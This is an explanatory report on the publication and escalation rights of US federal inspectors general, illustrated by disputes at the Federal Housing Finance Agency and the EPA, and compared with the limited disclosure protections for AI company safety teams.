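# Publication and escalation rights of inspectors general and AI safety teams

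## What inspectors general and AI safety teams are, and what a disclosure right consists of

An inspector general is the head of an independent audit and investigation office inside a United States federal agency. The office looks for waste, fraud and mismanagement in the agency's programmes, and the law lets the inspector general report its findings to the head of the agency, to Congress and often to the public. An AI safety team is a group of employees who assess, test for or manage the dangers of their own company's models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have such employees. Inspectors general and AI safety teams can see things that outsiders cannot because they work inside the organisations they monitor, but their superiors may not want a finding disclosed. Federal law settled decades ago much of what an inspector general may do in that situation,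 but it has settled very little for AI safety teams.

### The inspector general's office

Congress tried inspectors general in individual departments before creating a wider system. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces their history from a State Department office of 1959 to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which received an inspector general by statute in 1976 after congressional investigators had found widespread inefficiency and weak internal audit units there. The Inspector General Act of 1978 then created 12 such offices with a common design. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to remove a conflict of interest, because an auditor who answers to the manager of a programme has a reason to go easy on it.

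Under the U.S. Code, each inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency head or the next officer in rank, and under nobody else in the agency. Neither superior may stop the inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena in the course of one, though the Congressional Research Service notes that in some cases an agency head may do so on national security grounds. One stated purpose of the offices is to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and about progress in correcting them. The Senate committee expected this double line of reporting to cause friction, but judged the advantages far greater than the risks.

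Inspectors general have direct access to agency records. They hire their own staff and take complaints from agency employees, whose identity they must protect. The U.S. Code (*5 U.S.C. § 403*) also requires each of them to get legal advice from a lawyer who reports to an inspector general, so that they need not rely on the agency's own counsel. They can recommend changes, but management decides whether to make them, and inspectors general have no general power to overrule it. An inspector general can disclose that a recommendation was not acted on, so much of the office's influence depends on the rules about who is told and how soon.

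The primer counts 70 offices as of July 2026. The 1978 Act governs 63 of them, with 33 in cabinet departments and larger agencies and 30 in smaller bodies such as Amtrak and the National Science Foundation. The other seven have their own statutes, with somewhat different reporting and publication rules. These seven include the office at the Central Intelligence Agency and the one for the intelligence community as a whole, both of which come up later in this report.

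The President appoints 35 of the 70 inspectors general with the Senate's consent. The other 35 are appointed by the heads of the organizations they oversee. In both cases, the law requires selection based on integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations, regardless of political affiliation. People have long disagreed about whether it matters who makes the appointment. In 2009 the general counsel of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, argued that inspectors general are more independent when the official who appoints them is further removed from the organization they audit, which would make the second group less independent. Others have replied that presidential appointment brings politics into the job.

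The President may dismiss the inspectors general whom Presidents appoint, and agency heads may dismiss the ones they appoint. Where a board or commission runs one of the smaller bodies, two thirds of its members must agree to the dismissal in writing. Very few inspectors general, including the one at the Postal Service, can be dismissed only "for cause", meaning for a fault such as neglect of duty. For the rest, Congress requires only advance notice. The President must write to both houses at least 30 days before a removal with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Agency heads must give the same notice when they remove inspectors general whom they appointed under the Act.

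That rule did not stop President Trump from removing 18 inspectors general in January 2025 without the required 30 days' notice. Several sued, and a court agreed that the removals were improper. It did not order reinstatement at that preliminary stage, because the President could have given notice and removed them again after 30 days. The Congressional Research Service adds that a more recent Supreme Court ruling on removal protections, *Trump v. Slaughter*, leaves it unclear how far Congress could now tighten the law.

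Dismissal is only one form of pressure. The primer describes persistent vacancies in 2025 and 2026, and press reports of political appointees in management posts in some offices. It cites an early analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, which found that some offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than they used to. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that inspectors general run jointly. The shared website that carries most of their reports was offline for more than a month, along with several offices' own sites and the web forms the public uses to report fraud. The statute is still carefully designed, but the institution is under strain in 2026, so anyone who takes the inspector general as a model for AI companies should distinguish between the two.

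### The AI safety team's position

California has come closest to defining an AI safety team in law. California's *Labor Code section 1107* uses the term "covered employee" for someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These are the serious AI events that California requires frontier developers to report to the state, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, and each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify.

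These employees work under managers who set their tasks, budget and access to the models, and who can ordinarily reassign or dismiss them. The managers answer to a board of directors, which hears from the safety team largely through whatever channel the company has set up. The team works alongside outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test the developer's models or review its safety claims. Regulators are also outside the company, and confidentiality agreements limit what employees may tell outsiders. An executive who cancels a safety test halfway through may be acting unwisely, but breaks no rule like the one that protects an inspector general's audit.

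As of November 2026, no general law in the United States gives AI safety teams an office like an inspector general's. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with frontier safety statutes in August, while Congress was weighing many measures. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers and require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. As published accounts describe them, these plans would strengthen the position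 of individual employees and outside evaluators, but none would create an office inside the company whose inquiries executives could not stop.

Companies could voluntarily set up an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a developer might do so, drawing on the professional standards of corporate internal auditors. According to the paper, internal assurance has so far received little attention compared with external evaluations and published safety frameworks.

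California law does protect employees who speak up. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer also may not retaliate against the employee for such a disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief behind the disclosure. Large developers must also keep an anonymous reporting channel, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

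This is a real gain because it overrides confidentiality agreements for disclosures to those recipients, who do not include journalists or the general public. The rule does not give the safety team its own budget, the power to demand documents, or a head who can be dismissed only after advance notice to someone outside the company. It also does not yet cover everyone who does the work. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by California's governor recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

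Outside evaluators have more distance from management, but they still depend on the developers they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. The governor's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer pick their own. The Government Accountability Office's lawyer had much the same worry about inspectors general appointed by agency heads.

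### Four rights and duties

"Disclosure right" is a loose phrase for several separate powers and duties. The inspector general's scheme combines four of them.

An **escalation right** is a watchdog's right to take a problem past the managers responsible for it to a higher or outside body. Inspectors general use it when they send a recommendation to the congressional committees that oversee their agency, or report a suspected federal crime to the Attorney General. The U.S. Code requires them to do both.

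A **publication right** is a watchdog's right to release its findings to the public without management's consent. Inspectors general must post each recommendation on their office's website within three days of giving the agency head the final version, and the statute does not require the agency head to approve the posting.

A **transmission duty** is management's duty to pass on a watchdog's report unaltered and by a deadline. Under this duty, agency heads must send Congress the semiannual report, which describes the inspector general's work, and the seven-day letter, which concerns a particularly serious or flagrant problem. Both documents go through the agency head, whom they may criticise. Without the duty, the inspector general's access to Congress by that route would depend on the agency head's goodwill.

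The **right of comment** lets management attach its own reply to a report that it may not change or stop. This is partly for fairness, since inspectors general can be wrong. It also weakens the common argument that a report should be delayed because it is one-sided and needs more work. The agency head can make that objection in the reply, and Congress can judge it.

A company can grant some of these four without the others. It could let its safety team write to the board at any time but forbid it to publish anything. It could also promise to publish every safety report but reserve the right to rewrite the reports first.

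### Seven questions to ask of any disclosure right

Two arrangements with the same name can differ greatly in strength. The differences show up in the answers to seven questions:

1. Who may start a disclosure?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who receives it?
4. Can management edit, delay or stop it?
5. What deadline applies?
6. What may the sender withhold?
7. What happens if someone breaks the rule?

A trigger can be a date, an event or a judgement. People can argue for weeks about whether a problem is "flagrant", but not about whether 30 April has arrived, so the strength of a right that depends on such a word depends on who gets to apply it. Deadlines have a similar weakness, because their effect depends on when they start to run. A deadline of three days from the final version of a document doesn't limit how long the drafting takes.

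Three more terms concern withholding. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Classified information is information that the government protects from disclosure under an executive order, in the interest of national defence or foreign relations. Redaction means removing protected passages from a document before releasing it.

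The answer to the sixth question can also depend on who receives the report. The U.S. Code section on inspectors general's reports does not authorise public disclosure of classified information, material from an ongoing criminal investigation, or anything that another law specifically prohibits from disclosure. It also provides that, apart from a special rule for tax records, nothing in the chapter permits anyone to withhold information from Congress. Secrecy can therefore justify redacting the public version of a report without justifying cuts to the version sent to congressional committees.

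The section sets no fine for an agency head who withholds a report and relies instead on further reporting. The inspector general's semiannual report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, including budget constraints designed to limit its work and significant delays in access to information, along with the agency's justification. Whether this deters interference depends on how Congress responds.

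## Semiannual reports to Congress and the Federal Housing Finance Agency

The 1978 Act requires every inspector general it covers to file a semiannual report on fixed dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In October 2026, the inspector general's office at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates much of the American mortgage market, used its report to accuse the agency of obstruction. The agency had just cut the office's budget by more than 60 per cent.

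### The reporting calendar

Under the U.S. Code, inspectors general report on the six months ending 31 March and the six months ending 30 September. They must deliver these reports to the agency head by 30 April and 31 October, respectively. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the agency head must send it, with any comments, to the congressional committees responsible for the agency. Within 60 days of sending it, the agency head must make copies available to the public on request at a reasonable cost.

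The agency head's covering report must include figures on the money the agency recovered or saved after audits, and must explain why some agreed changes remain unfinished after more than a year. The agency head must also disclose any settlement the agency reached with an official who retaliated against a whistleblower, even if the settlement contains a confidentiality clause.

If an agency refuses to hand over a file on 1 April, the inspector general need not report the refusal until 31 October. Congress might not receive the report until 30 November, eight months after the refusal, and the public might not see it until 29 January, two months later. If the agency refused on 30 September instead, Congress would receive the report within about two months. Inspectors general can finish their reports sooner, and they can use the seven-day letter for problems too serious to wait.

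### What the inspector general must tell Congress

Much of the required content is routine statistics, such as the number of audits, the amount of money auditors questioned and the number of indictments. A few items are more awkward for the agency because they require the inspector general to tell Congress about conflicts that management might prefer to settle privately.

One such item is the list of recommendations the agency has not carried out. A separate law gives the agency head six months from an audit report to decide how to respond (the "management decision") and 12 months from the report to finish the resulting work. If the agency misses the 12-month limit, the inspector general must raise the matter in every semiannual report until the work is complete.

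An agency may be able to get a recommendation closed without carrying it out, though. In a compendium of open recommendations dated 1 September 2026, the FHFA's Office of Inspector General acknowledges that it relies on the agency's own materials and statements when it closes a recommendation (FHFA OIG, 2026). At that point it cannot always tell whether the agency has done what it agreed to do. The office later tests some closed recommendations.

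The inspector general must also describe any retaliation against a whistleblower, with information about the official responsible and any penalty the agency imposed. The report must cover any interference with the office and certain closed work that the office never made public, including investigations of senior officials.

Two reports from the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Office of Inspector General (FHFA OIG) show how much Congress learns from entries on closed work. FHFA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025) covers April to September 2025 and describes five inquiries that were closed without being published. In one, investigators found that an official who worked remotely had claimed about $8,000 for six trips to Washington, the official's formal place of work. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and the office referred the matter back to the agency. The entry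 names no one, but it gives a committee enough detail to request the file.

An entry in FHFA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, is much less informative. People had complained that senior leaders in one part of the agency dismissed concerns about accounting at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage companies that the agency regulates. The accounting was allegedly meant to inflate the companies' earnings and capital. The complainants also said that managers had retaliated against them. The office closed the inquiry after "confirming with FHFA that the issues had been reviewed and resolved". Congress can learn from the entry that the complaint existed, but not who reviewed the issues or what they found.

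Citing these items by number can cause confusion because there are two versions of the list. On 23 December 2022 a new law rewrote the list and cut it from 22 items to 16. Four days later another law moved the whole Inspector General Act into Title 5 of the U.S. Code, but used the Act's wording from October 2021. The main text of the Code therefore still has the old list, and the amendments appear only in the notes below it. The housing agency's office follows the amended version, and both of its reports end with an index of the 16 items.

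| Content of the report | Item in the main text | Item after the December 2022 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations not yet carried out | 3 and 10 | 2 |
| Significant management decisions that the inspector general disputes | 12 | None |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | 20 | 14 |
| Interference with the office, including by budget | 21 | 15 |
| Closed work never made public | 22 | 16 |

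Before the amendments, the inspector general had to identify each unfinished "significant" recommendation and summarise every earlier report that still had any recommendation outstanding. The amendments replaced these duties with a single duty to identify every unfinished recommendation, significant or not. They also replaced the requirement to report management decisions the inspector general disagrees with. The inspector general must now provide information about management decisions on earlier reports, whether or not he or she objects to them. An inspector general who disagrees with a decision can still tell Congress, because the list of required contents is a minimum, but the law no longer specifically requires it.

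### The removal of Joe Allen

Bill Pulte has been director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency since March 2025. Soon after taking office, he also made himself chairman of the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Under him, the agency sent prosecutors allegations of mortgage fraud against people President Trump regards as enemies, including New York Attorney General Letitia James, who has denied wrongdoing.

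Joe Allen became FHFA's acting inspector general in April 2025, and the White House dismissed him at the start of November. Reuters' *Trump ousts watchdog of US housing regulator involved in mortgage probes* cites unnamed sources on what he had been doing. Four said he had tried to give key information to the prosecutors pursuing James, and two of them thought the Constitution required him to do so. Three said he was preparing a letter to tell Congress that FHFA was not cooperating with his office. They said the agency's director would typically have received notice of such a letter, but Reuters could not establish whether Pulte knew of this one.

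*Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, a Talking Points Memo commentary hostile to Pulte, relays Wall Street Journal stories about complaints to Fannie Mae's ethics investigators that senior officials had improperly told staff to open the mortgage files of James and others. According to the Journal, the investigators took the matter to Allen's office, and he passed their report to the prosecutors, at least partly because it might have helped James's defence. Around the same time, the administration fired about a dozen officials from Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations unit.

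Nobody has proved why the White House removed Allen, and the reason could have been either disclosure or neither. In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2025), senators complained that the administration had given Congress no explanation and had ignored the rule requiring 30 days' notice. They assumed that this rule protects an acting inspector general. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, wrote in *Another Deeply Troubling Inspector General Removal* that the acting inspector general at the Department of Education had been removed in the same circumstances.

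Allen signed his last semiannual report on 30 September 2025, about five weeks before his removal. Under the heading on refused information and interference, the office had "no instances to report". FHFA had agreed to carry out all 42 of the recommendations that the office made in those six months. The trouble may have begun in October, or Allen may not yet have regarded it as interference. If it did begin in October, the report that would have covered it was not due until 30 April 2026, which is a good reason to write a letter instead. Allen also wrote to Congress between reports. Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, cites a letter that Allen sent him on 24 September.

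By the following spring, Christian Schrank was performing the inspector general's duties. His report covers the six months in which the White House dismissed Allen, and the office again reported no interference. This may be strictly correct, because the item concerns interference by the agency and the White House is not part of FHFA. But Allen had reportedly been about to complain about the agency's own behaviour. Anyone who read only the semiannual reports would have thought relations between the agency and its inspector general were normal.

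Congress had tried to limit the damage from a sudden removal. Under the December 2022 amendments, whoever temporarily replaces a removed inspector general must send the congressional committees information about the office's open work within 15 days. This includes the type of alleged offence, the quarter in which the inquiry began and the part of government involved for each investigation, and the subject, starting date and expected time of completion for audits and other reviews. Because the committees then know which inquiries were open, a successor who quietly drops one risks being noticed. The rule is less useful for a warning that the departing inspector general has not yet sent. It also refers to the removal of "an Inspector General" without mentioning acting ones, so whether it covers a case like Allen's is open to argument.

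### The records dispute and the $20 million budget

Almost a year later, a third official, the office's acting head James Hodge, made the formal accusation. The office's semiannual report for April to September 2026 reached lawmakers on 30 October. It alleged that FHFA had refused to provide records and information in at least three evaluations, which are reviews of how well the agency does its work, according to the Reuters article *Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says* (Taylor and Prentice, 2026). One evaluation concerned FHFA's oversight of a lender involved in apartment-building loans that had defaulted in June 2024.

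The office's general counsel had tried to persuade the agency by sending documents that set out the reviews Congress requires. In mid-August the two sides appeared to reach an "understanding" about the office's role. Two weeks later FHFA told the office that it was "drastically reducing" the office's funding. The office called this "an extreme escalation" of the agency's challenge to its authority and independence.

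The office had asked for $57.6 million for the fiscal year beginning on 1 October 2026, and FHFA gave it $20 million. On 30 September, Hodge wrote to eight senior members of Congress that the office would have to shed 70 to 80 per cent of its staff and stop "essentially all criminal investigations". About 40 investigators would lose their jobs, according to Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026). Eleven Democratic senators quoted Hodge's letter the next day in a letter of their own, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators put the results of the office's criminal work since 2011 at more than 1,270 convictions and nearly $75 billion.

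FHFA could make this cut without a vote in Congress because it funds the inspector general from the annual assessments it charges the companies and banks it regulates. According to Hodge's letter, FHFA had transferred the money on time "without exception" in every earlier year, but the arrangement worked only as long as directors chose to honour it. It also left the office financially dependent on an official whose conduct it might need to examine. Mother Jones noted reports that the office was investigating Pulte.

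Pulte's defence was that the office took up a larger share of total agency spending than comparable inspectors general did. The comparison is relevant but incomplete, because FHFA is a small agency that supervises very large companies, and the office investigates fraud against those companies as well as waste inside FHFA. FHFA OIG put the assets of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at about $7.8 trillion at the end of 2025. An office with that remit will look expensive beside the agency's own budget, even if it is efficient.

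The senators called the cut unlawful, citing a statute that requires FHFA to collect enough to cover "reasonable costs" and expenses, including those of the inspector general. The statute alone does not settle what is reasonable, so this argument could easily end the same way as the one about efficiency.

The sequence of events fits retaliation, but the budget calendar could explain the timing. An agency has to settle its budget before the fiscal year begins in October, so a decision at the end of August would not be strange in itself. The size of the cut is harder to explain. If Pulte only wanted to bring costs into line with other offices, he could have reduced them over several years without ending nearly all criminal investigations at once.

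FHFA also denied that it had withheld anything. A spokesperson told Reuters that staff had completed 56 document requests and attended 16 hour-long meetings for three recent reviews. These figures are evidence of some cooperation, but they don't refute the allegation, because the agency could have completed those requests and still refused the few that mattered most.

The office's publication record allows a partial check of its allegation that FHFA refused records for evaluations. FHFA OIG's *All OIG Reports* lists seven audits published between April and September 2026. One found that FHFA's network was not effectively protected against internal threats, so the agency was evidently not blocking all unwelcome work. The office published no evaluations in those months, compared with three in the same months of 2025 and two in the winter between. The gap is consistent with the allegation, but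 such small numbers could also reflect staffing or the timing of individual projects.

### What the October report achieved

Congress had learned about the budget from Hodge's letter a month before the semiannual report arrived. The letter drew a response within a day. Senate and House Democratic leaders called for Pulte's resignation. Williams (2026) reported on 5 October, in *In oversight preview, Dems demand FHFA's Pulte testify*, that Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee had asked for his testimony.

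The October report changed the meaning of the budget cut by adding the dispute over access to records. It dated the cut to two weeks after an apparent settlement of that dispute and identified reviews that the committees could ask about. From Hodge's figures alone, a member of Congress might have seen only an argument about how much oversight costs. Congress could also compare the October allegation with the office's earlier semiannual reports, in which Taylor and Prentice found no other instance of interference by FHFA in at least a decade.

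The report did not restore the funding. By 30 October, staff had received furlough notices, and the office's leaders were still talking to lawmakers about how to avoid mass job cuts. Section 405 requires an inspector general to describe a budget constraint meant to limit the office's work, but it gives Congress no power to suspend the cut while it investigates. The senators who protested belonged to the minority party, and the majority decides which hearings a committee holds and whether to compel witnesses to appear.

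The report also came late. The records dispute had begun by mid-August, but the formal account of it did not reach Congress until the end of October, a month into the new fiscal year. Periodic reports are good for showing that a problem has persisted, because they can repeat the same recommendation or complaint every six months, but they are poorly suited to stopping a decision that takes effect within weeks.

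### Whether the right survives the loss of its holder

Allen was one of many watchdogs to lose their posts. Government Executive's *Housing regulator watchdog ousted* (2025) reported that by November 2025 President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and replaced at least five acting ones. Most of the firings took place in January 2025. A court found the January firings improper but declined at a preliminary stage to reinstate anyone, because the President could have given notice and dismissed the same people 30 days later.

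That reasoning gives the notice period little value because it treats the period mainly as a short extension of somebody's employment. The period matters far more to an inspector general with something to report. Thirty days would have given Allen ample time to finish the letter he was reportedly preparing. Congress would also have received the notice, with detailed reasons, and the committees could have called him in and asked what he was working on. A ruling months later that the President should have given notice cannot restore that opportunity.

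The duty to report did survive, because it attaches to the office and whoever was in charge on 31 October still had to deliver a report. Hodge used his to make the sort of complaint Allen had reportedly planned. Hodge was also only an acting head, with no more job security than Allen, but his office was about to lose most of its staff anyway, which may have made it easier to speak plainly. It is unclear whether both men were concerned with the same records. If they were, Allen's removal delayed the complaint by almost a year.

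Some of the scrutiny moved to the Government Accountability Office, which Pulte does not control. In a letter of 1 December 2025, the office agreed to review whether FHFA had misused its authority and resources in the mortgage fraud accusations (Real Estate News, 2025). Eight Democratic senators had requested the review. Neither the White House nor FHFA can end it by dismissing an acting official, but it doesn't replace an inspector general who works inside the agency every day and can take complaints from its staff.

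Unlike a dismissal, a budget cut leaves the inspector general in place with every legal right to report, but removes the staff who would find something to report. Congress is entitled to advance notice before an inspector general is removed, while section 405 provides only for a description of a budget cut in the next semiannual report. Staff at the FHFA inspector general's office have heard that as many as 80 of them, about 80 per cent, could be cut, which would leave roughly 20 people to prepare the report due on 30 April 2027.

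## The seven-day letter and the Environmental Protection Agency

The housing agency's dispute with its inspector general over records had lasted at least ten weeks by the time the semiannual report describing it reached Congress. The law provides a faster option for emergencies, the seven-day letter, but inspectors general seldom send one. The inspector general's office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent them in 2013 and 2019, both times because officials would not give it information it had requested.

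### What the law requires

An inspector general who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the agency's programmes and operations must report them to the agency head immediately. The agency head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the appropriate congressional committees, and may add comments but must leave the report unaltered, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule began as section 5(d) of the Inspector General Act of 1978 and is now section 405(e) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. It binds 68 of the 70 inspectors general. The other two, at the Capitol Police and the Government Accountability Office, may send such letters but are not required to.

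Section 405 does not define "particularly serious" or "flagrant". The inspector general alone decides whether a problem qualifies, so the agency cannot block a letter by arguing about the threshold. This discretion also makes the duty hard to enforce against an inspector general who stays silent, because he or she can nearly always say that the problem looked ordinary at the time.

The clause does not cover what happens if the agency head keeps the letter instead of sending it to Congress. The rule under which recommendations go straight to the committees may not help, because a letter about missing records may contain no recommendation. But section 405 does not stop an inspector general from giving Congress a copy, just as James Hodge wrote to Congress directly about the housing agency's budget.

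The chapter does not permit anyone to withhold information from Congress, so an agency head can't cite it as a reason for holding back a letter. But section 405 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and an agency head could still claim a constitutional right to withhold it. Even when reporting to Congress, the inspector general's office must leave out anything that would identify a whistleblower who has not consented.

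In December 2022 Congress extended the seven-day letter to cover problems in inspectors general's own offices. Their joint council runs the Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against them. If the committee's chair learns of a flagrant problem in an inspector general's office, the chair must report it to that inspector general. The inspector general then has seven days to send the report to the President, Congress and the agency head, so, as with the original letter, the person who must forward the report may be embarrassed by it.

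### Ryan Jackson's two refusals

In May 2017 Deborah Swackhamer, who chaired EPA's Board of Scientific Counselors, testified before the House science committee. Ryan Jackson, the agency's chief of staff, had obtained a copy of her embargoed testimony before the hearing and emailed her about it. Three members of Congress suspected that he had tried to interfere and asked the inspector general to investigate. According to *Despite Requirements of Inspector General Act, Chief of Staff Refuses to Provide* (Sheehan, 2019), the inspector general agreed in November 2017 to find out how Jackson got the testimony, but the office did not start work until August 2019. By then Charles Sheehan was the acting inspector general.

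When auditors interviewed Jackson on 3 October 2019, he confirmed that he had received the testimony but would not say who had given it to him. The office's investigators also wanted to interview him about a separate matter. He had walked out of an interview with them in July and now refused to schedule another unless they told him the subject. They replied that the topics would be much the same as in July. Jackson called this unprofessional and told them not to contact him again unless they had something more substantive to offer.

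In mid-October, according to EPA OIG's *Seven Day Letter* (2019), the office's senior staff asked EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler and his associate deputy, Douglas Benevento, to make Jackson cooperate. Sheehan then met Benevento and the agency's General Counsel in person. On 21 October Jackson replied to the auditors, "I am not going to involve others or point fingers", and added, "Welcome to Washington." He offered the investigators written answers to written questions.

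On 24 October Sheehan emailed Wheeler the full text of a seven-day letter, marked as a draft, and gave Jackson until the end of 28 October to cooperate. Nobody replied, and Sheehan signed the letter on 29 October. In it he named five congressional committees that should receive the letter by 5 November, and asked Wheeler to confirm as soon as he had sent it.

Congress therefore learned of the matter 33 days after Jackson first refused the auditors, and the statutory week was the last and shortest part of the wait. The law requires inspectors general to report flagrant problems "immediately", which is hard to reconcile with a draft and a grace period. But Sheehan could fairly answer that one official's refusal may be a nuisance that his superiors can quickly correct, and that it becomes a flagrant problem when they know about it and do nothing.

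### The agency's legal reply

Wheeler sent the letter to the committees by the deadline, along with a memorandum in which the General Counsel, Matthew Leopold, argued that the agency was largely free to decide what the inspector general could have. Sheehan quoted and answered the memorandum two days later in EPA OIG's *Reply of Acting EPA Inspector General to General Counsel Memorandum* (2019).

Leopold argued that the Administrator controlled the information the inspector general sought and decided what counted as an adequate response. He said the Act did not authorise the office to conduct oral interviews, nor did it oblige an agency head to make an employee attend one. He also argued that the audit raised a separation-of-powers problem, because it concerned testimony to Congress, and how Congress takes testimony was outside an inspector general's remit. If the office was gathering information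 on Congress's behalf, he said, the agency rather than the inspector general should decide how to handle the request.

The Act's text gives some support to part of Leopold's position. It gives inspectors general access to "all records", but authorises them to "request" other information, which the agency head must provide as far as is practicable and lawful. The name of the person who sent Jackson the testimony may not have been in any record. Leopold could reasonably argue that a request for a spoken answer has a weaker legal basis than a request for a file.

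Leopold's broader claims are much less convincing. If the agency head decides what is adequate, the words "as far as is practicable and lawful" have no effect, and the office depends on the goodwill of the people it investigates. Sheehan pointed out that the audit concerned the conduct of an EPA official, and that the inspector general had chosen to undertake it after a request he was free to decline. He added that the agency had raised no constitutional objection when it first heard of the review in 2017, or in the two years before the letter. Leopold had also accused Sheehan of citing a subsection that did not exist, but Congress had added it in 2016, and Leopold had apparently used an out-of-date copy of the Act.

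Leopold also telephoned Sheehan to ask him to "toll" the letter, or pause its deadline. Sheehan answered that the Act gave him no such power. On his reading, neither side can withdraw a letter once the inspector general has sent it, so any negotiation has to happen before the deadline starts. The draft is therefore the most useful part of the process for an inspector general who prefers cooperation to confrontation.

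### Publication and what followed

The inspector general's office published the letter on 6 November (EPA OIG 2019), one day after Wheeler sent it to Congress. Section 405 requires semiannual reports to be released on request but has no equivalent rule for seven-day letters. The restriction on publishing parts of a criminal investigation did not apply because Sheehan had described the investigation involving Jackson as administrative.

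EPA used its right of comment extensively, posting Wheeler's covering letter, two memoranda by Leopold and a letter from Jackson with a dozen attachments. The agency insisted that it had "responded appropriately", according to The Hill's *EPA watchdog slams agency head as his chief of staff refuses to*. A spokesman also told the New York Times that Wheeler had directed Jackson to sit for an interview (Davenport, 2019, *EPA Watchdog, Citing ‘Open Defiance’ of Probes, Rebukes Top Agency Aide*).

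In December the chairs of three House committees wrote to Wheeler. They had first heard of the dispute through the seven-day letter, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Committee Chairs to Wheeler* (2019). They called Leopold's memorandum baseless, urged Wheeler to withdraw it, and asked for a briefing by 20 December.

Investigators interviewed Jackson on 18 December, after the two sides had spent a month negotiating conditions. Sheehan reported the outcome to the committees in a letter, which Bogardus (2020) obtained for *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down*. Jackson learned the agents' names and the general nature of the matter in advance, but did not see the questions and had no agency lawyer with him. Asked why he had given in, he said, "I just wanted it to be over with." Sheehan considered his cooperation complete, though far from timely.

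Sheehan published the auditors' report on 10 December without an answer to the question of who had supplied the testimony, and the auditors never got one. EPA did not retract Leopold's memorandum, and a spokeswoman said in January 2020 that the agency stood by it.

So the letter secured an interview for the investigation, on terms similar to those the investigators had offered in October, but it did not secure a name for the audit. The legal argument may explain the difference. Leopold's separation-of-powers theory gave Jackson a respectable reason to stay silent in the audit, which concerned congressional testimony. The investigation involved what Jackson called "personnel issues" and had no obvious connection with Congress.

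The letter also led the agency to state Leopold's theory openly. Before 29 October, the office had faced unanswered emails and a rude official. A week later, it had a written claim, sent to Congress over the Administrator's name, that it had a right to request information but not to receive it. Sheehan thought this claim would destroy the Act if it stood. Whether or not he was right, Congress could object to the claim only once the agency had stated it.

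### The Chemical Safety Board in 2013

EPA's inspector general also oversees the Chemical Safety Board, a small independent agency that investigates chemical accidents. In February 2013 the inspector general's office received a complaint that the Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, and two other senior officials were using private email accounts for official business. The Board withheld some of the messages investigators requested and redacted others. On 5 September 2013 Arthur Elkins, then the inspector general, sent Moure-Eraso a seven-day letter, according to a written statement by Sullivan (2015), an assistant inspector general in the office.

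Accounts differ on which inquiry prompted the letter. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, linked it to an investigation involving the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that receives whistleblowers' complaints. Investigators were examining whether an employee there had revealed the names of Board staff who complained. Washington Examiner's *EPA IG tells chemical safety board to produce documents* described the missing records as emails between senior Board officials and outside lawyers. The inquiries probably overlapped. Elkins (2014) testified that the Board had hired a private attorney to deal with the whistleblowers' complaints, and his office wanted the Board's communications about them.

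The law required Moure-Eraso to deliver to Congress a complaint about an investigation of himself. He delivered it, but EPA OIG (2015) reported in a memorandum to the President that he still refused to release the emails. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the Board cited attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer.

Two House committees opened an investigation. In June 2014, nine months after the letter, Elkins told Congress that the Board was still withholding the documents. The Board released some at the end of that month, but none of the emails the office had requested from Moure-Eraso's private account, according to The Hill's *Chemical board still not cooperating, investigator says*. By February 2015 the White House was reviewing the inspector general's report on him, according to Government Executive's *From Bad To Worse at Scandal-Ridden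 Safety Agency* (2015). His time as chairman ended in March, according to SEJ's *Chemicals*.

The letter probably did not produce that result by itself, since the Board also had poor morale and a backlog of unfinished reports, and several committees were pursuing it. But the letter did bring the refusal to the attention of members of Congress, who held a hearing. In both 2013 and 2019, the agency head sent the letter to Congress as required, and the inspector general's office still did not get everything it wanted. The seven-day rule requires an agency head to tell Congress about a refusal but does not require anyone to stop refusing.

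### How often inspectors general use it

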